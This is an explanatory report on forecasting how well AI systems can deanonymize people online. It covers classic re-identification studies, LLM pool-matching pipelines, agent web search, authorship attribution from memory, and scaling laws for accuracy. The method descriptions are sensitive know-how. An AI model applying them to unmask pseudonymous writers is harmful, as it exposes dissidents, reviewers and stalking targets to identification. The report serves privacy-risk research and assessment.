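# Forecasting how well AI can identify anonymous people online

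## What deanonymization is and what a forecast of it must state

Deanonymization, or re-identification, means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous text, account or record to the person behind it, or to another account of the same person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) lists governments looking for dissidents, companies that want to tie forum posts to customer profiles, and stalkers among the possible users. A forecast of deanonymization is an estimate of how often a method will succeed in conditions where nobody has tested it: with more people to choose among, more known about each of them, or a better AI model doing the search.

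An early case of deanonymization used film ratings from Netflix, then a DVD rental company. In October 2006 Netflix published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 of its subscribers, with the names removed, and offered a million dollars for a better recommendation system. Netflix said on the contest's web page that even someone who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't find them reliably in the data. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, took the public ratings of a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb) and looked for the same people in the Netflix records. For one user, the best-matching record scored 28 standard deviations above the runner-up. That record also included films the user had rated only in private, among them political documentaries and films about the life of Jesus. Narayanan and Shmatikov drew conclusions from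 these about the user's politics and religion. They couldn't confirm the match and relied on the size of the gap between the two scores.

### Terms, with a small example

The target is the anonymous text or account whose owner the searcher wants to find. The candidate pool is the set of people or accounts the searcher looks through, and N is its size. Auxiliary data is whatever the searcher knows or can look up about the candidates, such as posts, profiles and public records. Reference text is the part of that data that a candidate is known to have written, such as a blog under a real name. A search can also run in the opposite direction. In the Netflix case, the searchers started from a public profile, and the pool was the 480,189 anonymous records.

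Suppose a system receives 100 targets, each of which has a true match somewhere in the pool. It answers for 60 of them and abstains on the other 40 because its confidence is too low. Of the 60 answers, 54 are right. Precision is the share of answers that are right, here 54 out of 60, or 90%. Recall is the share of targets with a true match that the system correctly identifies, here 54 out of 100, or 54%. The operator can trade one for the other by changing the confidence required for an answer. If a stricter setting left 30 answers with 29 of them right, precision would rise to 97% and recall would drop to 29%. For this reason, researchers usually fix the precision and report the recall at that level, which for this system could be 54% recall at 90% precision.

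Other studies allow no abstention. They report correctness, written κ, which is the share of people the system matches correctly when it has to answer for everyone. If the system above had to guess on the remaining 40 targets too, and got 10 of them right, κ would be 64%. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, compute κ by treating each person in the pool in turn as the target. In the simplest case the searcher has a fixed set of facts, such as a birth date and a postcode, and can only guess among the people who share them. Someone in a group of four then has a one in four chance of a correct match, and averaging over the pool gives

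κ = (1/N) · Σ 1/|S(x)|

where |S(x)| is the number of people who have the same details as person x, counting x. The members of any one group add up to exactly 1 in this sum, so κ comes to the number of distinct groups divided by N. Three people with identical details make κ one third. If all three differ, κ is 1.

### From census tables to phone records

Deanonymization rests on the idea that a few facts about a person can together identify them, even if none of the facts is unique. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, trace this idea to 1959 work on linking vital records. They say it takes 33 bits of information to pick out anyone on Earth. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates, and 33 halvings reduce 8.6 billion people to one.

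In the field's best-known estimate, Sweeney (2000), *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, used 1990 census tables to calculate that 216 million of 248 million Americans, or 87%, were probably the only person with their combination of five-digit ZIP code, sex and date of birth. The share was 53% with town instead of ZIP code, and 18% with county. So many people are unique because the possible combinations far outnumber the people. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, five ZIP codes, two sexes and a hundred years of birthdays allow 365,000 combinations, but the city had only 54,805 voters. Sweeney bought the Cambridge voter list, which included names, addresses and those three facts, for twenty dollars. Hospital data that states released without names often included the same three facts alongside diagnoses, so anyone could join the two. AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, a page from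 Sweeney's own project, reports that she used a voter list to help find the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts.

Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the count on the 2000 census and got 63%. Both percentages measure uniqueness. To identify someone, a searcher also needs a list that includes the person's name and the right details. Sweeney later tried to identify people from their profiles in the Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers share health and genetic data. According to Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013), about 579 of the profiles gave all three facts, and she put a name to 241 of them, or 42%. The project confirmed 97% of the names, counting nicknames and variant first names as correct, while AboutMyInfo gives a range of 84% to 97%. Precision was therefore high,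 but Sweeney correctly named only 35% to 40% of the 579, well below either census figure. Recall, strictly defined, would be higher if some volunteers appeared in none of the records she searched.

The Netflix work mattered because it identified subscribers' records without demographic facts. Narayanan and Shmatikov scored each record by how well its ratings and dates matched what the searcher knew, giving more weight to films that few people had rated because a match on those is stronger evidence. Their program accepted the top record only if it led the next one by more than 1.5 standard deviations, and otherwise returned no match. It could single out 99% of the records given eight of a subscriber's ratings, two of them possibly wrong, and dates up to 14 days off. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68%.

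Those percentages come from simulations in which the researchers drew the clues from the Netflix records themselves. With real clues from IMDb, they identified two of the few dozen people they tried. They kept the sample small to respect the site's terms of service. For nearly all the others, the best-matching record scored no more than two standard deviations above the next best. This is to be expected, because Netflix had released the records of only about an eighth of its subscribers, and many IMDb users may never have subscribed. The researchers call the result a proof of concept and infer no success rate from it.

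Five years later, *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) examined fifteen months of mobile phone data on 1.5 million people, with each person's location recorded hourly to the nearest antenna. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of them. Making the data coarser helped little, because uniqueness fell roughly as the one-tenth power of the resolution. Data ten times coarser would still leave about four fifths of the original uniqueness. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* found that larger datasets do not solve the problem either. Here too, the searcher must already know where the person was at four moments, and the 95% does not include the work of finding that out.

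### Practical obscurity

Despite these results, most pseudonymous accounts stayed pseudonymous. Lermen and colleagues attribute this to the effort required, since the older methods needed data in tables. When there was only prose, a skilled investigator had to read it, which was worthwhile only for important targets.

American lawyers call this kind of protection practical obscurity. The phrase appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). A CBS correspondent and a press organization wanted any summary the FBI had of the criminal record of Charles Medico, a businessman. They argued that arrests and convictions were matters of public record anyway. The court ruled against them, holding that a person keeps a privacy interest in such a summary even when the separate entries are public. It saw a vast difference between a computerized summary and records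 that someone might find by searching courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country. European law has moved the same way. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen et al., 2026) cites a 2014 judgment in which the EU's highest court made Google remove from its search results a sixteen-year-old newspaper notice about a man's past debt.

Practical obscurity depends on the price of a search, and that price is falling. Paleka and colleagues report that AI agents matched professional investigators at an eighteenth of the cost when both answered intrusive questions about consenting volunteers. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 for each profile their agent tried to identify, and they conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous users. That is a strong conclusion, given that many of the people in the tests had never tried to hide, but the cost figures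 are reason enough to include a price in any forecast. A method that works half the time would endanger a few people whom somebody badly wants to find if it cost $5,000 per person, but would be worth running on everyone in a forum if it cost $2.

### Naming, linking and inferring

Naming a person means finding a target's real identity. Linking means showing that two accounts belong to the same person, whether or not anyone knows who that is. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comment histories in two and matched the earlier part to the later one, but correct matches did not reveal the users' names. A link reveals a name only if one of the two accounts already shows it, as a LinkedIn profile does.

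Inferring attributes means working out facts such as someone's city, job or income from what they write. The resulting description may fit thousands of people. In a city of a million, knowing that someone has a job held by one resident in a thousand leaves a thousand candidates, and the searcher needs about ten more bits of information to get down to one. Success rates for inferring attributes can be mistaken for success rates for identifying people. Lermen and colleagues describe AutoProfiler, a system by Du and colleagues that extracts sensitive attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85% to 92% accuracy. To connect those attributes with real identities, Du and colleagues searched LinkedIn by hand.

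Paleka and colleagues build dossiers with an agent that starts with a known person and looks for hidden facts. Their eighteenfold saving applies to profiling, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of naming an anonymous writer.

### The form of a complete forecast

A complete forecast fills every blank in a sentence of this kind: *a given system, with so much text about the target and so much about each candidate, in a pool of size N with match prior π, will reach a stated recall at a stated precision, at a stated cost per target, by a stated date.*

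The match prior π is the probability that a target has any true match in the pool. A forecast must state π because any match returned for a target with no true match is wrong, so precision falls as such targets become more common. It must also state N, the number of candidates, because a larger pool contains more people who resemble the target by chance. Rocher and colleagues give an example in which a method has a κ of 99% among 100 people and 80% among 1,000, and their scaling law forecasts about 21% among 10,000.

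In one result from Lermen and colleagues, a language-model agent that searched the web by itself correctly named 226 of 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. It gave 25 wrong names and abstained on 86 users (the published counts leave one user unaccounted for). The headline "AI identifies 67% of Hacker News users" would omit the agent's precision (90% of the names it gave were correct), and so hide the 25 wrong names and any harm to the people wrongly named.

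A description of the targets matters even more. All 338 users had linked to their LinkedIn profile in their public Hacker News biography, which let the researchers check the answers. A language model then removed names, handles and personal links but left in employers and interests. The researchers say that such profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. Every target also had a public profile under a real name, so π was in effect 1. The 67% is close to irrelevant for someone who has no such profile and has kept their working life out of their posts.

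The headline also lacks a pool size, and the experiment had none, because an agent on the open web has no fixed list of candidates. The same researchers did use fixed pools when they matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts with a different system. Recall at 90% precision was 68.3% with 1,000 candidates and 55.2% with 89,000. The amount of data on each person made a far bigger difference. In another test, the researchers tried to link Reddit users' comments in one film forum to the same users' comments in others, using only opinions about films. About half of the users had only one film title in common between the two sets of comments. Recall at 90% precision was 8.5%, even though the pool held only 9,781 candidates.

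## How language models identify an anonymous writer

Lermen and colleagues got their 67% result on Hacker News with agent search, in which a model searches the open web by itself, and their 55% result with pool matching, in which a system compares a target with a fixed database of candidates. Some models can also name a writer from memory, without a database or web access. A forecast has to treat these three methods separately because their success depends on different things. For example, a larger database makes pool matching harder but has no effect on a model that answers from memory.

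### Pool matching

Lermen and colleagues divide pool matching into four stages, which they call extract, search, reason and calibrate. The design follows Narayanan and Shmatikov's work on Netflix but starts from ordinary posts instead of a table of ratings.

In the extract stage, a language model turns each person's writing into a short profile. For Hacker News users, the profile summarises their comments, the stories they submitted and their biography. In a test on Reddit users with hundreds of comments each, a cheaper model first removed comments that contained no information about their author. A stronger model then listed traits that were unusual and likely to last, such as a home city or profession.

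In the search stage, another model converts each profile into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and the similarity of two profiles is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The value is 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. The system computes each candidate's embedding only once, so comparing a new target with 89,000 candidates takes little more than arithmetic.

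The true match usually scores well but often doesn't rank first. Among 10,000 Reddit profiles, it was one of the 15 most similar for about 80% of targets. An embedding represents a whole profile as a single point, which captures overall resemblance better than it captures one revealing detail. Suppose the target is a nurse in Portland who keeps bees and once worked on a fishing boat. The accounts of several other beekeeping nurses in Portland may score as high as her second account, even if only her second account mentions the boat.

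In the reason stage, a language model reads the shortlisted profiles and can notice details such as the boat. For Hacker News, the shortlist had 100 candidates. One model chose the most likely candidate, or none, and a more capable model then checked that candidate against the target. Lermen and colleagues illustrate the process with invented film fans. The target loved an actor's performance in a rooftop fight. One candidate gave the film a similar score but mentioned only its visuals, and another thought the actor was miscast. The model chose a third, who praised the same actor in the same scene.

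The calibrate stage determines which matches the system reports. For Hacker News, the checking model gave each match a confidence score, and the system reported only matches above a minimum score. For the Reddit histories, the researchers ran a tournament. A model repeatedly judged which of two proposed matches was more plausible, and the results were used to rate every match, much as chess players are rated from their games. A tournament needs a large batch of targets, so it can't help someone looking for one person.

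The reasoning stage helped most when errors had to be rare. The researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. At 99% precision, adding the reasoning stage to search raised recall from 4.4% to 45.1%. At 90% precision the gain was smaller, from 26.3% to 54.2%. A version of the Netflix method adapted to professional details had a recall of 0.1% at both precision levels.

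The 45.1% figure is uncertain, because the same researchers report 33.0% for the same number of candidates and the same precision in their test of different pool sizes. They don't explain the difference, but a few confident mistakes can shift the result a great deal, since a recall of 45.1% at 99% precision means about 445 right answers and only four wrong ones. Even the lower figure is almost eight times what search alone achieved in that test.

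Reasoning cannot recover a match that the search stage left off the shortlist. *ECHO* (Wang and Luo, 2026) measured this limit with a system that links anonymous peer reviews to the reviewer's own paper. Many conferences require people who submit papers to review each other's work, so a reviewer's own paper is often among the submissions. Finding it narrows the reviewer down to that paper's authors. Wang and Luo took 298 reviews from a platform where reviewers sign their names, removed the names, and compared each review with a median of 414 submissions. The system combined 46 measures of similarity and passed the top 20 papers to a language model for a final ranking.

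The shortlist of 20 contained the right paper for 67.4% of the reviews, so no model doing the final ranking could have exceeded that rate. A cheap model ranked the right paper first for 34.6% of the reviews, and a stronger one did so for 56.4%. A shortlist of 100 would have contained the right paper for 81.5% of the reviews but would have required about five times as many model calls.

Language models can also do the older kind of matching, between records in tables, without an expert to design the method. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the records of 1,000 Netflix users and plain-language instructions, and let it write and run its own code. From two imprecise ratings, GPT-5 found the right user 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for Narayanan and Shmatikov's method. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 averaged 53.3%, but its results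 varied widely between samples. With eight ratings, both models and the older method exceeded 97%, so GPT-5's advantage was confined to cases with very little data.

### Agent search

An agent reads what is known about the target, makes up search queries, reads the results and follows leads until it has a name or gives up. Lermen and colleagues gave their agent a summary of each person's posts. For the Reddit users, as for those on Hacker News, they first removed direct identifiers. They tested four groups:

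| Targets | Right | Wrong | No answer | How the researchers knew the true identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 338 Hacker News users | 226 | 25 | 86 | LinkedIn link in the user's biography |
| 25 Reddit users in academic forums | 13 | 5 | 7 | Real name in the username |
| 36 Reddit users in a career forum | 9 | 1 | 26 | The user had posted a LinkedIn link |
| 33 interviewed scientists | 9 | 2 | 22 | They had no record and judged each match by hand |

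Recall ranged from 67% on Hacker News to 25% in the career forum. Lermen and colleagues think it was lower in the career forum because many posts there discussed software engineering in general terms and mentioned no employer or project. Precision, the share of the agent's answers that were correct, was 90% in both of those groups and 72% in the academic forums. The career forum figure is based on only ten answers.

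The researchers could verify identities in the first three groups only because those users had revealed them. The scientists are the only people in the table whose identities the researchers did not already know. In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, 125 of them with scientists, after removing some identifying details.

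Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, was the first to try to identify the scientists. A language model picked out 24 interviews that mentioned published work. An agent then searched the web for publications that fitted each description and rated its confidence in each one. Li repeated the search until no new matches got the top rating. Seven interviews had a top-rated match, and Li accepted six after comparing the transcripts with the publications. The paper discussed in the seventh was probably still under review. The AI interviewer had made the task easier by asking follow-up questions that drew out more details of each project.

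Li had no list of participants to check these matches against. Some of the six matching publications were theses, which have one author, but a paper with several authors leaves several possible interviewees. The result is therefore better described as six of 24 interviews matched to a publication than as six of 24 scientists identified. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their transcripts, and it described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

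Lermen and colleagues' agent named 11 scientists, but the researchers rejected two because the transcripts contradicted those scientists' profiles. They report that the remaining nine are 50% more matches than Li's six, but acknowledge that nobody can fully verify the accuracy of either result. Ko and colleagues also counted six matches in the same data, but can't tell whether they are the same six people. Together, the three studies make it very likely that some of the scientists are identifiable, but they don't provide a reliable rate. The rate also depends on which scientists are counted, since nine is 27% of the 33 who discussed past research but 7% of all 125.

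Ko and colleagues had the same difficulty with search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006. They selected 40 histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests, and their agent produced ten names that they could support with public evidence. Such evidence shows that a name fits but doesn't prove that it is correct. They could check the results better in a test on ChatGPT conversations, because the logs came from a group of at most 12 people. Given 30 conversations, the agent named one person, who belonged to the group.

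*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) used made-up interviews so that the correct answers would be known. Wen and Li started with 822 people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where users invite questions about their lives and work, and collected facts from the web pages these people had linked to. A language model wrote an interview around each person's facts, and the researchers removed names and other direct identifiers. Human judges asked to tell these interviews from Anthropic's real ones were right 49.3% of the time, no better than chance. The five best set-ups identified 47% to 48% of the people, even though Wen and Li blocked all search results from r/IAmA.

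They also switched off web search for four of the models. Three of them, whose weights anyone can download, still named between 15% and 28% of the people, so some of what looks like successful searching is memory. With search on, one of the three, Kimi K3, searched for the right name before any result had shown it in 22.4% of all interviews, and only after a result had shown it in another 19.1%. When Wen and Li reran the first group without search, Kimi K3 still got 81% right, compared with 25% of the second group. For a model like this, a forecast based only on what the web contains would miss about half of the successes.

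### Naming from memory

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested how well models identify authors from memory alone. A model receives a single text and must name its author, state its confidence and list its reasons. It has no web access, list of candidates or writing samples to compare. The researchers also had to keep their own details out of the test. In an early trial, a coding tool quoted the account holder's email address when attributing a text that the account holder had written.

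A model could name a text's author simply because it had memorized the text and the author's name in training. To avoid this, Desai and colleagues used writing that was private or very recent. The largest set was 15,136 reviews by 3,342 reviewers from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. One of the researchers, who had access because he had helped run the conference, did this part of the study without showing the reviews to his co-authors. The other sets included journal reviews, research papers, short stories and Reddit comments, nearly all from after late September 2026.

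Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model in the study, named the author for 55% of the ICML reviews and 31% of the Reddit comments. It had never seen the reviews, so it must have used what it had learned about the reviewers from other writing. On Reddit a correct answer was a username, so the model could link a comment to an account without revealing who owned it. For research papers, naming any one author counted as correct.

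The reasons the model lists concern both what a text is about and how it is written. For one signed review in a *Nature* journal, Fable 5.2's reasons included the reviewer's self-description as a wellbeing researcher, a specialist's view of how income relates to happiness over the long run, British spelling, and slightly non-native syntax. For a short story by Joyce Carol Oates, they included the theme, sentences without subjects, and menacing speech without quotation marks. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, so tests that change the text are better evidence.

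### Style and content as evidence

The most obvious clue in a review is a citation of the reviewer's own work. Desai and colleagues found such self-citations in 106 of 1,559 public reviews. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 80% of these and 17% of the rest. The citations explain only part of this gap, because a detector classed about half of the reviews without them as written by AI, and models can hardly ever name the person behind such reviews. Excluding those reviews would raise the 17% to about a third. Reviewers who cite themselves may also have published more, which would make them easier to recognise even without the citation.

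Even without a citation, the topic might be enough to identify an author, since some problems have only a few people working on them. To test this, Desai and colleagues took 34 recent papers on language processing that the detector had classed as human-written and gave Claude Opus 5.5, a slightly older Anthropic model, different amounts of each. With five keywords about the topic, its answers included one of the authors for 12% of the papers. This rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and 76% with the full text.

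The researchers asked the model different questions in the three versions of the test. In the keyword and abstract versions, they asked for two people likely to work on the problem, one junior and one senior, and told the model that they were not asking who wrote the paper. They asked for the author only in the full-text version, so part of the rise from 53% to 76% may come from the change of question. The full text also adds arguments and citations as well as more of the authors' prose, so the rise doesn't isolate the effect of style. The test used 34 papers, so each one changes a percentage by about three points. The test does show that a five-word topic reveals little about who wrote a paper, while an abstract often reveals a lot.

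*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) found a similar signal in abstracts with older models. Each model saw a title and abstract and had to rank five possible authors, who were the true author and four experts in the same field. All the papers had appeared after the models' training. The best model ranked the true author first 42% of the time, against 20% for random guessing. Twenty graduate researchers managed 11% on the same kind of task. Gloire and Mitra present this as a nearly fourfold advantage for the model, but because the researchers scored below chance, it is fairer to say that the model did about twice as well as random guessing.

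They also varied how similar the wrong candidates were to the true author. When the wrong candidates came from unrelated fields, the model narrowed the five names to about two and kept the true author 84% of the time. When they were the most closely matched experts, it kept almost three names, and the true author was among them in only about half of the cases. Much of the identifying information in an abstract is therefore the research area, which does little to distinguish close colleagues.

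The effect of style is harder to isolate. To roughly estimate it, Desai and colleagues had a model rewrite each text to disguise its style while keeping its meaning, then repeated the test. On private reviews written by their own team and two students, the accuracy of two models fell from about 41% to 15%. On research papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 35% to 31%. Style seems to matter much more in short reviews than in papers full of technical detail, though the rewriting may also have made some of the content less precise.

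Wang and Luo measured evidence from content and style in the same system. To compare style, they replaced technical terms, numbers and citations with placeholders, leaving function words, punctuation and sentence structure. They also used a ready-made authorship model on the unmasked text, so their style evidence is not entirely free of content. The system ranked the right paper first for 28.9% of reviews using content alone, 24.8% using style alone, and 34.6% using both. Content provided 1.12 bits of information and style provided 0.43. After an AI heavily paraphrased the reviews, content still provided 1.09 bits, but style provided only 0.17. The combined system still ranked the right paper first for 20.5% of the paraphrased reviews.

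Measurements of writing style can also help a language model that judges style poorly. Stylometry, the traditional approach, counts features such as sentence length, punctuation and the variety of words. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) added such counts to an agent built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The agent had to decide whether a particular journalist wrote a news article, given 500 of that journalist's other articles. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.68 from reading alone and 0.83 with the counts. When GPT-4.1 had fewer samples, it tended to call any two articles very different in style, even if both were ordinary formal news. Even with the counts, the score fell to 0.36 when the agent had to tell ten journalists apart.

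If someone posts about databases on a work account and about divorce under a pseudonym, the two accounts may have almost no content in common, so a searcher would have to rely on style and the occasional biographical detail. Peer reviewers are easier to identify because they write about the subjects they publish on. Success rates from reviews therefore probably overstate how often people who keep their subjects apart can be identified.

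### What limits each route

Pool matching can only find people in the database. Zhang and Zhang measured how much the database matters by asking their agent for 20 possible authors of each of 1,000 news articles. Using web search and its own knowledge, the agent included the true author 1.2% of the time. With a database of journalists and their work prepared in advance, it did so 78.1% of the time, but it put the true author first for only 7.8% of articles. News is especially difficult because reporters rarely write about themselves. But someone who wants to match a whole forum will still need to collect and store the candidates' writing first.

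The main obstacle for agent search is retrieving the target. In Wen and Li's experiments, agents gave the right name 91.2% of the time when the target appeared in material they had retrieved, but even the best set-up retrieved the target in only 53.3% of interviews. Searching for longer didn't help much. The five most accurate set-ups had almost the same accuracy, though their average running times ranged from 41 to 258 seconds. A transcript that is safe when released may not stay safe, because agents may later have more material to search. Li points out that an interview about unfinished research may become identifiable once the paper comes out, and that future agents may be able to read material behind paywalls.

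A model that answers from memory is limited by what it learned in training. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 to rate, from 0 to 3, how familiar it was with each ICML reviewer's name. It identified none of the reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. Such a model therefore mostly can't identify people who have written little in public, however distinctive their style. Deleting old posts may keep well-known writers out of a future database or search result, but it doesn't affect a model that has already trained on those posts.

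## Forecasting accuracy as the candidate pool grows

### Early tests on large pools

For decades, researchers who identified authors by writing style rarely chose among more than a few hundred candidates. In *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) tested how well style alone could identify an author among 100,000 bloggers. A team in Israel had already tried 10,000 authors, but its method also used what people wrote about.

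Their program turned each blog post into about 1,200 numbers, such as the frequency of words in capitals, the number of words that appear only once, and measures of grammatical patterns. The researchers removed three posts from a blog, treated them as anonymous, and had the program rank all 100,000 blogs as possible sources. The right blog came first in 20% of cases and was among the top 20 in 35%. A random guess would be right once in 100,000 tries. When the program answered only if it was confident, precision rose from 20% to over 80%, while recall halved to about 10%.

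Posts from one blog tend to share a subject and a tone, which makes this test easier than many real searches. For a harder test, the researchers used Google profiles to find about 2,000 pairs of blogs by the same person. Given one blog of a pair, the program had to find the other among 99,999, and succeeded about 12% of the time. In his own summary, *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), Narayanan reports that accuracy "drops off gently" as the number of authors grows. He forecasts that the methods will keep working on larger pools, but gives no figure for a million bloggers or ten million.

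Early studies of phone location data found that a few places and times single out almost everyone in datasets of up to 1.5 million people. El Emam, a critic of those studies, estimated that four such points would single out only 1% of people in a dataset of about 20 million, which was far too low. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye tested his reasoning in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (2021). Using three months of records from 1 million phone users, they counted how many people were unique in random samples of increasing size. With three known points, the share fell from 98% among 100,000 people to 93% among 1 million. Among 1 million people, it was still 98% with four points, and 69% with two.

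El Emam's method treats everyone in the full dataset as either unique or identical to exactly one other person. As a sample grows, each person's double becomes steadily more likely to be included, so the estimated share of unique people falls in a straight line. Farzanehfar and colleagues found that 86% of people were unique in a sample of 200,000 when two points were known about each person. From that result, the method predicted 30% for 1 million people, but the true share was about 70%.

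To look beyond 1 million, they built a simulation based on when people use their phones, how often they visit their main locations, how many records they leave, and where the antennas are. It gave 93% for 60 million people with four known points. The simulation probably runs slightly high, since its estimate for 20 million people (99%) is above the 98% measured at 1 million. They also proved a minimum that doesn't depend on the simulation. The curve gets flatter as it falls, so it can't drop below a straight line that continues its present slope. With four points, this minimum is 73% for 20 million people and 22% for 60 million. The proof rules out El Emam's 1%, but the range from 22% to 93% is too wide to be much use as a forecast. With five points, the minimum for 60 million rises to 87%.

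### A scaling law for correctness

Rocher and colleagues looked for one family of curves to cover census data, phone records, faces and writing. They started with fixed details such as a birth date and a postcode, where κ is the number of distinct groups divided by N. Forecasting κ therefore means forecasting how many new groups appear as the pool grows.

Let pᵢ be the share of the population that fits description i. The chance that nobody in a pool of N people fits it is (1 − pᵢ)^N, so the chance that at least one person does is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N. Adding this up over all descriptions gives the expected number of groups, and dividing by N gives

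κ(N) = (1/N) · Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N]

Suppose there are 2,155 possible descriptions, all equally common. The formula then gives:

| People in the pool | Expected number of groups | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 2,134 | 0.21 |
| 100,000 | 2,155 | 0.02 |

With 100 people, nearly everyone has a unique description. By 10,000, almost all the descriptions are in use, so almost anyone added after that shares one with someone else. A researcher who stopped at 1,000 people would have seen only the gradual start of the decline in accuracy.

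Some real descriptions are much more common than others. Far more people work as teachers than as lighthouse keepers, for example. Rocher and colleagues summarize this variation with two numbers. Entropy, h, is the average amount of information in a person's description, measured in bits. It is about 11 bits for the 2,155 equally common descriptions. Tail complexity, γ, describes how much of the population has very rare descriptions. It is −1 when there is a limited number of equally common descriptions, 0 when descriptions ranked from most to least common get rarer by a constant factor, and 1 when there is a very long tail of rare descriptions.

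Entropy alone is a poor predictor of κ, although the rule that 33 bits can identify anyone on Earth relies on it. Thirty-three bits correspond to 8.6 billion equally common descriptions, but among 8.6 billion people many would share a description by chance, and κ would be about 63%. κ also depends on the tail of the distribution. At 40 bits of entropy and the world's population, Rocher and colleagues calculate a κ of 99% when γ is 0 and 45% when γ is 1. When γ is 1, much of the information belongs to people with extremely rare descriptions, and everyone else shares the common ones. Although the heavier tail lowers κ here, the number of people who are unique in the pool keeps rising as the pool grows if γ is above 0, whereas it eventually falls to zero if γ is below 0.

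To turn the two numbers into a curve, Rocher and colleagues use a Pitman-Yor process, a standard statistical model of how things fall into groups. People join the pool one at a time. If n people have already formed K groups, the next person starts a new group with probability

(α + d·K) / (α + n)

and otherwise joins an existing group, most likely a large one. The parameter α controls how readily new groups form at the start, and d controls how long they keep forming. Each pair of values for h and γ corresponds to one pair for α and d. Rocher and colleagues prove that the expected correctness is then

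κ(N) = (1/(N·d)) · [ Γ(1+α)·Γ(N+d+α) / (Γ(d+α)·Γ(N+α)) − α ]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When d is above 0 and the pool is large, the formula becomes much simpler: each tenfold increase in N multiplies κ by about 10^(d−1). In that range κ loses a constant fraction of its value each time, where a straight line would lose a constant number of percentage points.

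A forecaster can apply the law without any personal data, using only success rates from at least two pool sizes. The forecaster fits h and γ to these rates, giving more weight to the larger pools because their measurements are more reliable. The fitted curve then gives κ for any larger pool.

Machine-learning methods don't fit the theory exactly. Two photographs of one face are never identical, so there are no groups of people with the same details. Rocher and colleagues acknowledge that the law has no theoretical guarantee here. They argue that a trained model compresses each person's changing data into something like a fixed fingerprint, and they test whether this approximation works.

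### How large the errors are

The tests covered 476 curves. Of these, 400 came from fixed details such as census answers and browser settings, and 18 from sets such as installed apps or shopping orders. The other 58 came from machine learning applied to faces, phone locations, social contacts and writing. Rocher and colleagues fitted the law to the small-pool part of each curve and compared its forecast with the result for the full pool. They did the same with rival curves, and with a random guess anywhere between zero and the last measured value. Typical errors, in percentage points, were:

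| How much larger the full pool was | Law, fixed details | Law, machine learning | Exponential decay, machine learning | Polynomial, machine learning | Random guess, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.1 | 10.2 | 17.5 | 26.2 | 19.1 |
| 100 times | 12.2 | 18.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 25.4 |
| 1,000 times | 29.0 | 23.4 | 34.0 | 38.6 | 28.7 |

These are root-mean-square errors, which count large misses more heavily than small ones. The law had lower errors than every rival in the table, but its forecasts quickly became less useful as the pool grew. For a machine-learning method and a pool 1,000 times larger, the law was only about five points better than a random guess. The often-quoted error of 5.1 points applies to fixed details and a tenfold increase, and the error for machine learning was twice that. Even when the researchers fitted the law to the complete machine-learning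 curves, with nothing left to forecast, its error was 6 points, compared with 1.3 for fixed details, so its shape is only approximately right for these methods.

The machine-learning results also come from just four earlier studies, each of which contributed several variants of its method. Only one of the four was about writing, and none used a large language model.

### Faces and writing style

Two of the machine-learning methods correctly identified about the same share of people in a pool of 100, but their forecasts for larger pools were very different. One was FaceNet, Google's face-recognition system, which other researchers had tested on up to a million photographs. The other was a neural network for comparing writing samples, and its developers had tested it on up to 500 authors.

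For faces, γ was 1.0 and κ fell very slowly, by only about a twentieth with each tenfold increase in the pool. According to the law, a single photograph would be enough 62% of the time to pick the right person out of 7.53 billion. For writing, γ was 0.33, and κ fell quickly once the pool exceeded 100 to 1,000 people. Rocher and colleagues concluded that identifying a commenter among a small set of forum authors is a real risk, but that doing so among all the internet users of a country "might currently work only for a few outliers" with unusual styles or topics.

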